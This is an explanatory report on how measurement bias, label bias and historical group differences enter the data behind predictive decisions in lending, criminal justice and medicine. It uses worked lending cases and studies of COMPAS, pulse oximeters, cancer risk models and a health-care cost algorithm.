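# Measurement bias, label bias and unjust group differences in the data behind predictive decisions

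## How past records become predictions

Lenders, courts, hospitals and employers often have to make decisions about people before they can know what matters most, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, a defendant will reoffend or a patient will fall seriously ill. Many now rely on a predictor, a statistical rule that a computer fits to the records of earlier people and applies to new ones. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, describe such rules used in banking, medicine, college admissions and criminal justice.

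The records often differ between social groups. One group's files may hold more late payments, arrests or defaults than another's. Sometimes the gap comes from errors in the predictor's inputs or in the recorded outcomes. It can also be a real difference produced by an unjust history. The right response depends on the cause, which is often impossible to determine from the records alone.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) uses two imaginary engineers to show why the source of a problem matters. One finds that a smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's, and she improves it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as less suitable for a job, and collecting more records of women doesn't help. His records contain other people's ratings instead of the candidates' actual qualifications,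 so every new record could have the same fault as the old ones.

### From record to decision

A lender, for example, trains a predictor on a table in which each row describes a past borrower. Most of the columns hold features, the recorded facts that the predictor takes as input, such as income, savings and past late payments. One column holds the label, the recorded outcome that the lender trains the predictor to predict, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. The label stands in for the true outcome, which is what the lender wants to know.

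The label in a dataset can differ from the true outcome. Courts care about crime but have records of arrests, and hospitals care about medical need but may have only records of spending. Arrests and spending are proxies, measured quantities that stand in for something nobody measured. Even with default, someone has to decide what counts. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) uses American credit-score statistics from 2003 covering about 174,000 people. In those statistics, poor performance meant being at least 90 days late on one or more accounts, or having a new collection-agency account or an adverse public record. That definition counts someone who paid in full, but 95 days late, as a poor performer.

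A training algorithm then looks for the rule that best reproduces the labels from the features. In the simplest picture the result is a lookup table: if 300 of the 1,000 past borrowers with a certain income and payment history defaulted, a new applicant with the same income and history gets a score of 0.3. Writing X for the features and Y for the label (1 for default, 0 for repayment), the ideal score is

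r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

the share of people with features x whose label is 1. Real records are too thin for a literal table, because the possible combinations of features soon outnumber the borrowers. The algorithm therefore fits a formula, for instance a weighted sum of the features, that comes as close as it can to the labels across all the rows. The true outcome appears nowhere in this procedure. A pattern that comes from bad bookkeeping and a pattern that comes from people's finances enter the formula in the same way.

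Developers usually hold back part of the records and test the finished predictor on them. This shows whether the predictor fits the training records too closely and fails on new ones. If a lender habitually records outcomes wrongly, the test won't reveal it, because the held-back records come from the same files.

A lender must still turn the score into a decision. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) describe a bank that estimates each applicant's risk s(x), picks a cutoff t, and refuses the loan when s(x) ≥ t. The best cutoff depends on how much the bank loses by lending to someone who defaults and by refusing someone who would repay. For illustration, Barocas and colleagues suppose that a default loses six times what a repaid loan earns. If the chance of default is p, the expected gain on a loan is then (1 − p) − 6p, which is positive only when p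 is below one in seven. Given the same scores, a lender that lost less on each default would set a higher cutoff and lend to more people.

Training without the column for sex or race can produce nearly the same predictor as training with it. This is because many ordinary features correlate slightly with group membership, and enough of them together reveal it.

### Comparing groups

Most arguments about whether a predictor treats groups fairly use a small set of measures. In the table below, the outcome is default, and flagging an applicant means predicting default and refusing the loan. Some authors instead count repayment as the "positive" outcome, which swaps false positives with false negatives.

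| Term | Definition | In lending |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of a group that has the outcome | The share of the group's borrowers who default |
| Statistical parity | Equal selection rates across groups | The lender approves the same share of each group |
| Error-rate parity | Equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates, or both, across groups | The lender refuses the same share of each group's would-be repayers, approves the same share of each group's would-be defaulters, or both |
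| Calibration | People given the same score have the outcome equally often, at the rate the score states, in every group | Of the applicants scored at 10%, one in ten defaults, in group A and in group B |

Statistical parity is also called independence or demographic parity. The false positive rate is the easiest measure to misread. It is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the predictor flags. In lending, where the outcome is default, it is the share of people who would have repaid whom the lender refused. The share of refused applicants who would have repaid is a different number, because its denominator is everyone the lender refused.

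None of these measures guarantees fair treatment. An employer can reach statistical parity by hiring the same share of applicants from each group, even while choosing carefully from one and carelessly from the other. Calibration is compatible with a version of redlining, the practice of refusing loans by neighbourhood. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a bank that scores people on their neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the scores are calibrated, and the bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas. Critics of error-rate parity object that when base rates differ, even the most accurate predictor possible will generally have unequal error rates, so forcing them to be equal makes the predictions worse for somebody. Defenders reply that error rates show who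 is harmed by the mistakes, which is worth knowing even when the mistakes are hard to avoid.

Error-rate parity and calibration generally conflict when base rates differ. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people in one group would default, and 400 of 1,000 in another. A predictor flags three quarters of the would-be defaulters and one eighth of the would-be repayers in both groups, so the error rates match. In the first group it flags 150 defaulters and 100 repayers, so 60% of the flagged people would default. In the second it flags 300 defaulters and 75 repayers, so 80% would. The predictor is not calibrated across the groups, because the same flag indicates a different level of risk in each. Both criteria can be met only in special cases, such as when the predictor never errs.

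This conflict became famous through COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* recounts the dispute. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend were much more likely than white ones to have a high-risk score. But Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both findings were true, and Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova then proved that such a conflict is almost unavoidable when the groups' base rates differ.

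Barocas and colleagues point out that their proof for yes-or-no predictions covers error rates and predictive value in the same set of predictions. It does not cover the combination of a calibrated score and the error rates of decisions made by applying a cutoff to that score. This limit matters in practice because a lender with a calibrated score can often equalise the error rates of its decisions by giving each group its own cutoff, sometimes with an element of chance, but two applicants with the same score may then get different decisions.

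Calibration is the easiest of the three to achieve, because ordinary training tends to produce it for each group, at least roughly, provided the features reveal who belongs to which group. But calibration and error rates both compare predictions with outcomes, and a lender's only record of outcomes is the labels, so a score can match the labels perfectly in both groups and still be wrong about the borrowers.

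### Three lenders, three kinds of gap

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) describes a bank whose records show men repaying their loans more often than women. He suggests that clerks may have been more lenient with men's deadlines, or that women may more often have been single parents with unpredictable expenses. He also offers a less plausible explanation, that the gap reflects only personal choices. The bank treats both of the first two as effects of unjust social structures that should not count against future women applicants. But uneven leniency distorts borrowers' records, whereas unpredictable expenses actually make repayment harder.

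The next three cases adapt Binns's example to separate such explanations. In each case, a lender trains a predictor of default on the records of 1,000 past borrowers from group A and 1,000 from group B.

**Case 1: wrong features.** In both groups, 800 people repay and 200 default, and the lender records all of these outcomes correctly. Late-payment marks appear on the records of 200 people in A (20%) and 400 people in B (40%). All of A's marks are accurate, but 200 people in B have a mark for a payment they made on time, perhaps because the branch that served them was slow to enter payments. Without these false marks, the two groups would have the same number of marks.

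**In case 2, the labels are wrong.** Again 800 people in each group repay and 200 default, but this time the features are accurate. The lender wrongly records 100 of B's 800 repayers as having defaulted. This could happen if a clerk waits for a late final instalment when the borrower belongs to A, but writes off the same loan as a default when the borrower belongs to B. The records then show a repayment rate of 80% for A and 70% for B.

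**Case 3: a real difference.** Every feature and label is correct. In A 800 people repay, and in B only 700 do. Past discrimination left the members of B with smaller savings, so they more often default after a broken boiler or a few weeks without work, which a member of A could cover from savings. The records show repayment rates of 80% for A and 70% for B, as in case 2.

The true default rate is 20% for both groups in the first two cases, but in the third it is 20% for one group and 30% for the other.

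### What to call them

The literature has no settled names for these faults, and "measurement bias" varies the most in meaning. Suresh and Guttag use it for problems in choosing and measuring both features and labels, which would cover both case 1 and case 2. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) uses a narrower term, "measurement selection bias", for distortions in the predictive features, and gives the example that men tend to underreport pain compared with women. According to *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020), "measurement bias" in epidemiology covers any bias that arises from errors in observation, whether the source is a badly calibrated instrument or an investigator who hopes for a particular result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "measurement error" instead and extends it to samples that do not represent the population.

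The meaning of "label bias" varies somewhat less. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues use it for cases where the outcome of interest is observed only with measurement error, and Corbett-Davies and Goel use it in much the same way. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) simulates it by flipping a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, as in case 2 if repayment is the positive label. Other sources classify label problems differently. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) separates a label that measures the wrong thing from one that measures the right thing with errors that vary by group, and calls the second "label measurement bias". Its example of the second is a pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen and errs more often on darker skin. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) uses "label or label choice bias" for a label that does not mean the same thing to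 everyone it describes.

In *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, Edenberg and Wood (2023) see value in saying exactly which bias one means, but they warn against using "bias" as a neutral word for any departure from a standard. People who demand an end to algorithmic bias usually mean an end to injustice, and a company can dismiss them by replying that every statistical system is biased in some sense. Their worry is a good reason to keep the names for recording errors narrow, so that an accurate record of an unjust situation is not mistaken for a clerical problem or, worse, for no problem at all.

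In this report, *measurement bias* means error in the features that differs between groups, as in case 1. *Label bias* means systematic error in the recorded outcome, chiefly error that differs between groups, as in case 2. Case 3 is a *historical difference*, a real and correctly recorded difference between groups that past social conditions produced. Suresh and Guttag call a related category "historical bias" and say it can exist even when the measurement and sampling are perfect. This report uses "difference" because "bias" implies that something about the world is not as it should be, whereas a gap produced by past conditions may be just or unjust, and deciding which takes a moral argument.

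## Errors in the features

In case 1, a slow branch put late-payment marks on the files of 200 borrowers in B who had paid on time. Measurement bias includes more than such clerical errors, and many errors in features are not measurement bias, so the term needs an exact definition.

Write X for a person's true value on some feature, X̃ for the recorded value and A for the person's group. The feature has measurement bias when people with the same true value tend to get different records depending on their group. In symbols,

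P(X̃ | X = x, A = a) ≠ P(X̃ | X = x, A = b)

for at least one true value x. In case 1, take x to be "paid on time". Nobody in A who paid on time has a mark, but 200 of the 800 such people in B do, so the two probabilities of a mark are 0 and 25%.

Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, add the condition that the label depends only on the true feature, so a false mark doesn't itself make anyone default. In practice it could, if other lenders saw the mark and refused the credit that a borrower needed to keep up with payments. The mark would still be false, but it would help a lender predict repayment.

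### Noise, shifts and unequal error

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) starts with the example of a person's height. Repeated readings with a ruler take the form ĥ = h + ε, where h is the true height and ε is the error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches h. The paper also cites research by Toma and colleagues, who found that men and women both overstate their height on dating websites, but that men do it more often and by more. Averaging the reported heights would not remove these errors, because they tend to be in the same direction.

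Suppose that a lender asks applicants for their income. If they round it carelessly, some up and some down, the result is random noise. The feature then predicts less well, because the people who report £30,000 include some who earn more and some who earn less, and everyone's score moves towards the average. If every applicant overstates income by £1,000, a trained predictor loses nothing. The lender's records show how often people who *report* £31,000 repay, and the next applicant who reports £31,000 has exaggerated just as much. (A shared error does matter when someone applies a fixed cutoff that was chosen for accurate figures.)

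When only group A exaggerates its income, the same recorded income corresponds to a lower real income in A than in B, so a single rule will be too generous to A and too harsh on B. Noise can also amount to measurement bias if one group has more of it. Even if the errors average zero in both groups, the lender learns less from the feature about the noisier group, and that group's most creditworthy members are harder to identify.

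A test for measurement bias between groups has to compare people with the same true value. If an instrument reads too high for sick people and too low for healthy ones, its average error will differ between two groups when one is sicker, even though its error is the same for any two equally sick people.

### From a trait to a number

Unlike height, the qualities that lenders and employers care about often can't be observed directly. Social scientists call such qualities, which include job stability and reliability, constructs. To get a number, somebody has to choose an observable quantity to represent the construct and then a way of measuring that quantity. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes an employer who takes "employee quality" as the construct, past salary as its observable stand-in, and average salary over the last three years as the measurement.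 The payroll figures can be accurate and still be a poor guide to quality, for instance if a past employer paid women less for the same work.

Jacobs and Wallach borrow two kinds of test from the social sciences. A reliability test checks whether the measure gives similar results when the trait hasn't changed. They mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score, computed by a statistical model from pupils' test results, was 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Validity is harder to establish, and they divide it into seven aspects. The table applies these aspects to income as a measure of socioeconomic status, mostly with Jacobs and Wallach's examples.

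| Aspect of validity | Question | Income as a measure of socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | Mostly; a chief executive comes out above a barista |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole trait and nothing else? | No; a wealthy artist with a low income scores too low |
| Convergent | Does it agree with established measures of the trait? | Partly; fuller measures also count wealth, education and occupation |
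| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other trait by accident? | A perfect correlation with gender, or none with race, would be a bad sign |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Probably, for things like buying habits, at least among the richest and poorest |
| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers already believe about the trait? | Largely; low income goes with poor health, though rich students are an exception |
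| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Errors in measured income can cost people benefits |

The last row refers to Universal Credit, the British benefits system. It added up the wages a claimant received during a one-month window, which began when the person applied. Human Rights Watch found that someone with a monthly salary of £1,000, paid on 30 March and 29 April, could appear to earn £2,000 a month. Jacobs and Wallach point out that the developers could have caught this by moving the start of the window and checking whether the calculated income changed. The error mainly affected people with irregular paydays, a group that a check by race or sex could easily miss.

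A measure can pass all seven tests on the pooled data and fail in one group, especially a small one, so checking for measurement bias requires running the tests on each group separately. The choice of comparison measure also matters, because two measures built from arrest records will tend to agree, and their agreement provides no information about the crimes that police missed.

### References, arrests and days worked

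The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical employer who judges applicants' reliability by references from their previous employers. Those employers, perhaps without realising it, are quicker to call a woman unreliable for occasionally missing work than a man who misses just as much. This fits the definition because the recorded value depends on sex even when the true value is the same.

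Drug arrests are less straightforward. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a white and a Black defendant who have made the same number of drug sales and pose a similar risk. The Black defendant probably has more arrests, because police arrest minorities for drug crimes more often than white people who commit the same offences. A predictor that uses arrests as a stand-in for sales will then rate him as the higher risk. Yet every arrest on his file may really have happened. As a count of arrests the feature is accurate, and it has measurement bias only as a record of sales. (Using arrests as the outcome to predict raises a different problem, label bias.)

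In the hardest of these cases, Adriaensen and colleagues consider "days worked in the past three years" as a proxy for job stability. Three years contain about 780 weekdays. A woman who took six months of maternity leave and returned to the same job has worked about 650 of them, and so has a man who quit his job and took six months to find another. If stability means the likelihood of staying in a job, the feature understates the woman's stability.

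But a lender might also care about days worked because six months on reduced pay can use up someone's savings, whatever the cause, and that could make repayment harder. In that case the label depends on the days themselves, the added condition in Adriaensen and colleagues' definition fails, and part of the gap between men and women is a real difference in circumstances. Whether "days worked" has measurement bias therefore depends on what it is supposed to measure and on how it affects repayment, neither of which can be determined from the attendance records.

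### Correcting the error with accurate labels

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that errors in features, unlike errors in labels, are usually easy to deal with statistically. If the labels are accurate, the developer can include group membership in the model or fit a separate model for each group. A model for predicting violent crime might then give past drug arrests less weight for Black defendants.

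This works because the score now depends on the person's group as well as the recorded feature. It becomes P(Y = 1 | X̃ = x̃, A = a), the share of people in group a with record x̃ who had the outcome. A lender can count how many marked borrowers in B repaid without knowing which marks are false, or even that some are. The count is correct if the lender recorded repayment correctly.

Adding a column for the group may not be enough. In a simple weighted sum, the column only shifts all of a group's scores by a fixed amount. The model must also include what statisticians call an interaction, which lets the weight of the doubtful feature differ between groups.

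The same correction handles the wider problem of features that lack what the legal scholar Ian Ayres calls "subgroup validity". A feature has subgroup validity if it predicts equally well in every group, and it can lack this even when every record is correct. For example, Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a woman is usually less likely than a man with a similar criminal record to go on to commit a violent crime. A score that ignores sex can therefore overstate women's risk, which is why Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. The correction works whether the cause is bad records or a real difference in how the feature relates to the outcome, so nobody needs to know which it is. For the same reason, its success doesn't show that the records were bad.

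### What happens in case 1

In the first lender's records, 40% of people who actually paid late go on to repay their loans, as do 90% of those who paid on time. The table compares scores from a model that ignores group membership with scores from one that includes it.

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid | Actual rate | Score ignoring group | Score using group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, marked | 200 | 80 | 40% | 57% | 40% |
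| B, correctly marked | 200 | 80 | 40% | 57% | 65% |
| B, wrongly marked | 200 | 180 | 90% | 57% | 65% |
| A, unmarked | 800 | 720 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B, unmarked | 600 | 540 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Of the 600 marked borrowers, 340 repaid, so the group-blind model gives each of them about a 57% chance of repaying. That is too high for A's marked borrowers and too low for B's. Across all borrowers, the model predicts that 83% of A and 77% of B will repay, but the actual rate is 80% in both groups. When the model includes group membership, the predicted rate becomes 80% in each group and the scores are calibrated.

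Suppose the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 70%. It refuses all 600 marked borrowers under both models, so the correction doesn't change any decisions. The lender still refuses 10% of the would-be repayers in A and 32.5% of those in B. The people it refuses include the 200 in B with false marks, who should have been approved, since 90% of them would repay.

A 60% cutoff would get the wrongly marked borrowers in B their loans, but the lender would also approve the 200 people in B who did pay late, while refusing people in A with the same history and the same 40% chance. The 65% score is right on average for B's marked borrowers but wrong for each of them. Dropping the marks is no better, because everybody then scores 80% and the lender can't identify late payers in either group. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that discarding information like this can have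 effects similar to redlining.

Adriaensen and colleagues model how errors arise with a small program that gives each kind of error a probability for each group, and they train the predictor together with that program. The probabilities can come from background knowledge or from a small sample with both the true and the recorded values. In case 1, such a sample would show that half of B's marks are false. If the lender still sees only the mark, the best score for a marked applicant in B is ½ × 40% + ½ × 90% = 65%, the same figure as before, because the lender can't tell from the group column who actually paid on time. The method has an advantage if the lender later obtains clean payment histories, since it can then remove the error program and apply the underlying predictor to them directly.

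### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter shines red and infrared light through a fingertip to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. The reading is a feature when a doctor or a treatment rule uses it to decide who needs help, and researchers can check it against a blood sample from an artery. *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry* reports an experiment on live pigs in which pigment made the absorption of red light less sensitive to changes in oxygen. This helps explain why the devices read too high in people with darker skin.

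*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a widely used comparison from a study in the New England Journal of Medicine. Among patients with reassuring pulse oximeter readings of 92–96%, blood oxygen was actually below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white ones. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients*, a study of American veterans in general hospital care, found that Black patients' readings had both a larger average error and more scatter, so a good earlier reading offered them less reassurance about the next one.

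Race is a crude guide to skin colour, however. In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin tone with a handheld instrument in 903 intensive-care patients at 24 English units. They tested five fingertip devices that the National Health Service had given to Covid patients to use at home, and compared 11,018 readings with arterial blood samples. At the same true oxygen level, the devices read on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin.

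That small shift had large effects near a cutoff. Patients in the home scheme were supposed to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues found that when the true level was 92% or less, devices showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of cases for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the device. A fixed cutoff can't adjust for the shift, though a predictor trained on outcomes might have.

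False alarms, however, were less common in patients with darker skin. All five devices read too low when oxygen was high, so a slightly higher reading was often more accurate. Martin and colleagues reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin. Their patients were critically ill, which may limit how well the results apply to people at home, and only 16% of the blood samples showed oxygen of 92% or lower. Still, the study reveals a weakness in the current international standard for oximeters, which requires tests on only ten people, has no requirements for skin tone, and uses a measure of overall accuracy that differences of this size barely affect. Draft American guidance from January 2025 recommends at least 150 participants with varied skin tones, but would still accept a gap of 1.5 points at the oxygen levels studied.

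It is less clear how much harm the error does. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concluded that undetected low oxygen is probably more common in Black patients but that there was too little evidence for firm conclusions about the consequences. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, tried to isolate the effect of the readings. Using two large sets of American intensive-care records, they estimated how Black patients' treatment would have changed if their oxygen measurements had followed the pattern seen in white patients, with their other measurements unchanged. They found very little effect on how many patients went on a ventilator and a larger effect on how long they stayed on one, though its size differed between the two datasets. Intensive-care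 doctors often have arterial samples as well, which may protect their patients from a bad reading, while someone alone at home with a fingertip device has no such check.

Engineers may be able to remove the error at its source. In a pilot study, *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*, a prototype that uses lasers instead of the usual light-emitting diodes showed almost no difference by pigmentation. If larger trials confirm this, lasers would remove errors that adjusting readings by race would leave, because a single adjustment for all Black patients would be too large for some and too small for others.

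### Family history and race

Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) provide the best direct test of the group-aware correction, in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*. They used data on 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in the American South, 69% of them Black, to predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years. A family history of the disease is a known risk factor, but earlier studies had found that doctors document it better for white patients. Black participants had a slightly higher rate of cancer, yet 5.9% of them reported a family history, compared with 8.4% of white participants. They also answered "don't know" more often.

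Among white participants, a reported family history was associated with 1.74 times the odds of cancer (95% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.38). Among Black participants, it had no detectable predictive value, with an odds ratio of 0.98 (0.72 to 1.29). Zink and colleagues then built two models with the usual risk factors, one without race and one that included race and let the weight of family history differ by race.

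The race-blind model underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk, and the adjusted model was better calibrated for both. The adjustment barely improved how well people were ranked by risk, and neither model ranked them well. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the score for Black participants went from 0.608 to 0.611. But the adjustment changed who would be screened. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half of the sample with the highest predicted risk under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the adjusted one.

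Zink and colleagues consider underreporting an important cause of the difference, and their results held up when they changed how they coded family history, how they defined the cancer outcome and which social and economic factors they controlled for. A rough calculation suggests that underreporting can't fully explain the difference. Suppose that 10% of Black participants really had a family history, that it raised their risk as much as it did for white participants, and that only 5.9% reported it. People with an unreported family history would be such a small part of the remaining 94% that the odds ratio would fall only from 1.74 to about 1.7. A fall to 0.98 would require another cause as well, such as false reports of family history, a real difference in how it relates to cancer, or chance. The adjusted model is better calibrated whichever explanation is right.

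The adjusted model also has the same limit as the corrected model in case 1. When a Black woman knows for certain that her mother had colorectal cancer, the model barely raises her predicted risk, because reports like hers haven't predicted cancer in her group. If the reason is that other people's records are bad, the model makes almost no use of accurate information about her.

### When the group is off limits

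The correction needs information that the decision-maker may not be allowed to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the law in most contexts prohibits using race or sex as a proxy for things like loan repayment. Corbett-Davies and Goel explain that American courts also apply heightened scrutiny when government bodies base decisions on race or sex. Certain race-conscious college admissions were still lawful when they wrote in 2018, but the Supreme Court struck such programmes down in 2023. Wisconsin's separate tools for men and women show that the law doesn't always rule out using this information.

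*Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a formula that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. The adjustment made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnoses and access to transplants. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that medical societies have since been moving to remove race from clinical algorithms.

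Defenders of group-aware models can reply that the kidney formula and the cancer model use race very differently. The formula built in an assumption about Black people's bodies, whereas Zink and colleagues estimated the adjustment from recorded cancers and found that leaving race out would mean recommending fewer Black patients for screening. A ban on using race can thus hurt the people it was meant to protect. This is a good argument against banning race from every clinical model, but it depends on accurate outcome records. Zink and colleagues caution that the adjustment may not help when the label is biased.

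A lender whose regulator forbids the group membership column can't use this fix, but it can still improve the feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of counting only arrests for violent crime, which researchers think are less subject to bias than arrests in general. In case 1, the lender could ask every marked applicant, in both groups, for a bank statement showing when the disputed payment left the account. This takes time and money, but it requires no information about group membership, and it separates the 200 people in B with false marks from the 200 who really paid late.

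## Errors in the outcome label

In case 2, a lender recorded defaults for 100 people in B who had repaid. Adding group membership to the model fixed the scores in case 1, but it can't help here because it relies on counts of how many people in each group repaid, and those counts are now wrong.

Write Y for the label, as before, and Y* for the true outcome. The label is biased between groups when people with the same true outcome tend to get different labels depending on their group. In symbols,

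P(Y = 1 | Y* = y, A = a) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Y* = y, A = b)

for people who repaid (y = 0), people who defaulted (y = 1), or both. In case 2 the lender records a default for none of A's 800 repayers and for 100 of B's 800, or 12.5%. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* uses a simpler test, which asks whether the label matches the true outcome equally often in each group. That catches case 2, but it would miss a lender who recorded 100 false defaults in B and overlooked 100 real ones in A, since 90% of the labels would be right in both groups.

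Label errors can do harm even when they are equally common in every group. If a lender wrongly records a default for one in ten people who repaid, its predicted risks of default will be too high, and with a fixed cutoff it will refuse people it should approve. If the errors are random, the scores keep their order, so a hospital that treats the 100 highest-scoring patients would still mostly choose the right ones. Errors confined to one group change the order of the scores as well as their level.

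### Slips, substitutes and judgements

The lender in case 2 chose the right outcome to record but recorded it inaccurately. A hospital makes the same sort of mistake when a test misses a disease more often in one group than in another.

In other cases every entry is correct, but the label measures something other than the outcome that matters. A college that wants successful students may train a predictor on grades, and a court that cares about crime may train one on arrests. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* calls this a "construct gap" and traces it largely to convenience. For example, insurers keep meticulous claims data because money depends on it, and developers later use the same data to predict illness. Checking such data for clerical errors won't reveal the gap.

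A label can also be a person's past judgement, such as a supervisor's rating of an employee. The same paper cites research by Sap and colleagues, who found that annotators were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English. It then tests how such labels affect a predictor, using 1,471 tweets, each labelled by about ten crowd workers. For every tweet, the researchers kept the label from the worker with the largest bias against African American English. They compared these labels with more careful ones from workers who were told to consider context. Judged by the biased labels, the predictor was more accurate on African American English than on other tweets, and the gap shrank with more training data. Judged by the careful labels, it was less accurate on African American English, and the gap grew. The test was designed as a worst case, but it shows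 that a developer who relies on the labels to identify the disadvantaged group can pick the wrong one.

These faults can occur together. An employer who uses promotions to measure skill is relying on a proxy, and managers' prejudices may also have influenced who was promoted.

Because the definition refers to the true outcome, the same column can be a good label for one purpose and a biased one for another. Next year's medical costs are what an insurer needs to predict for its budget, but they may be a poor guide for a hospital looking for its sickest patients.

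### Missing outcomes and different decisions

A lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can arise even when every recorded label is correct. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk prediction in the courts, explains why it is hard to infer how jailed defendants would have behaved from the behavior of released defendants with the same file. A judge also sees things that aren't in the file, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo. If these influenced the decision, the two groups may differ even though their files match.

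Kleinberg and colleagues partly made up for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants by using courts that assign cases to judges at random. Suppose one judge releases 60% of defendants and another releases 80%. Random assignment makes their caseloads similar, so the lenient judge's records contain outcomes for the kind of people the strict judge would have jailed. Outcomes are still missing for defendants whom even the most lenient judge jails, so the researchers had to try different assumptions about them. A lender could get similar information by approving a few randomly chosen applicants whom it would normally refuse.

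A label can be complete and accurate but still measure the wrong thing for the decision at hand, as *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) argues with a well-known medical example. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on models that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit to hospital. One model, trained on the same records, predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and had often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved lives. If the hospital had used the model to decide whom to admit, it might have sent asthmatic patients home.

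The deaths were counted correctly, but the records showed who died under the care they actually got, while the doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Tal calls this mismatch target specification bias and distinguishes it from label bias and from the use of a poor proxy. Better record-keeping can't remove it, because records can't include the results of decisions that were never made. The same problem can affect loans. If a lender charged B higher interest, B's labels would show how its members coped with expensive loans, which is a poor guide to how they would cope with cheap ones.

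### Medical costs and medical need

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial risk scores to help choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used of these tools. Unusually, they could see its inputs, its scores, the label it predicted and what later happened to the patients. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's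 total medical cost in the current year.

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients at the same score.

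However, the algorithm looked fair when measured against its own label, cost. Among patients with the median score, average costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, and the two groups' costs were also close at every other level of risk. The scores were calibrated for cost but overlooked much of the difference in illness, because the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Black patients had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. To explain the lower costs, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients may struggle to get transport or time off work even when insured, and that Black patients may trust doctors less or receive different treatment from them.

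To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real predictor could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which nobody knows in advance.

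A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could do. The researchers trained three new predictors, again without race, and changed only the label. The table describes the patients each predictor placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Label | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
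| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

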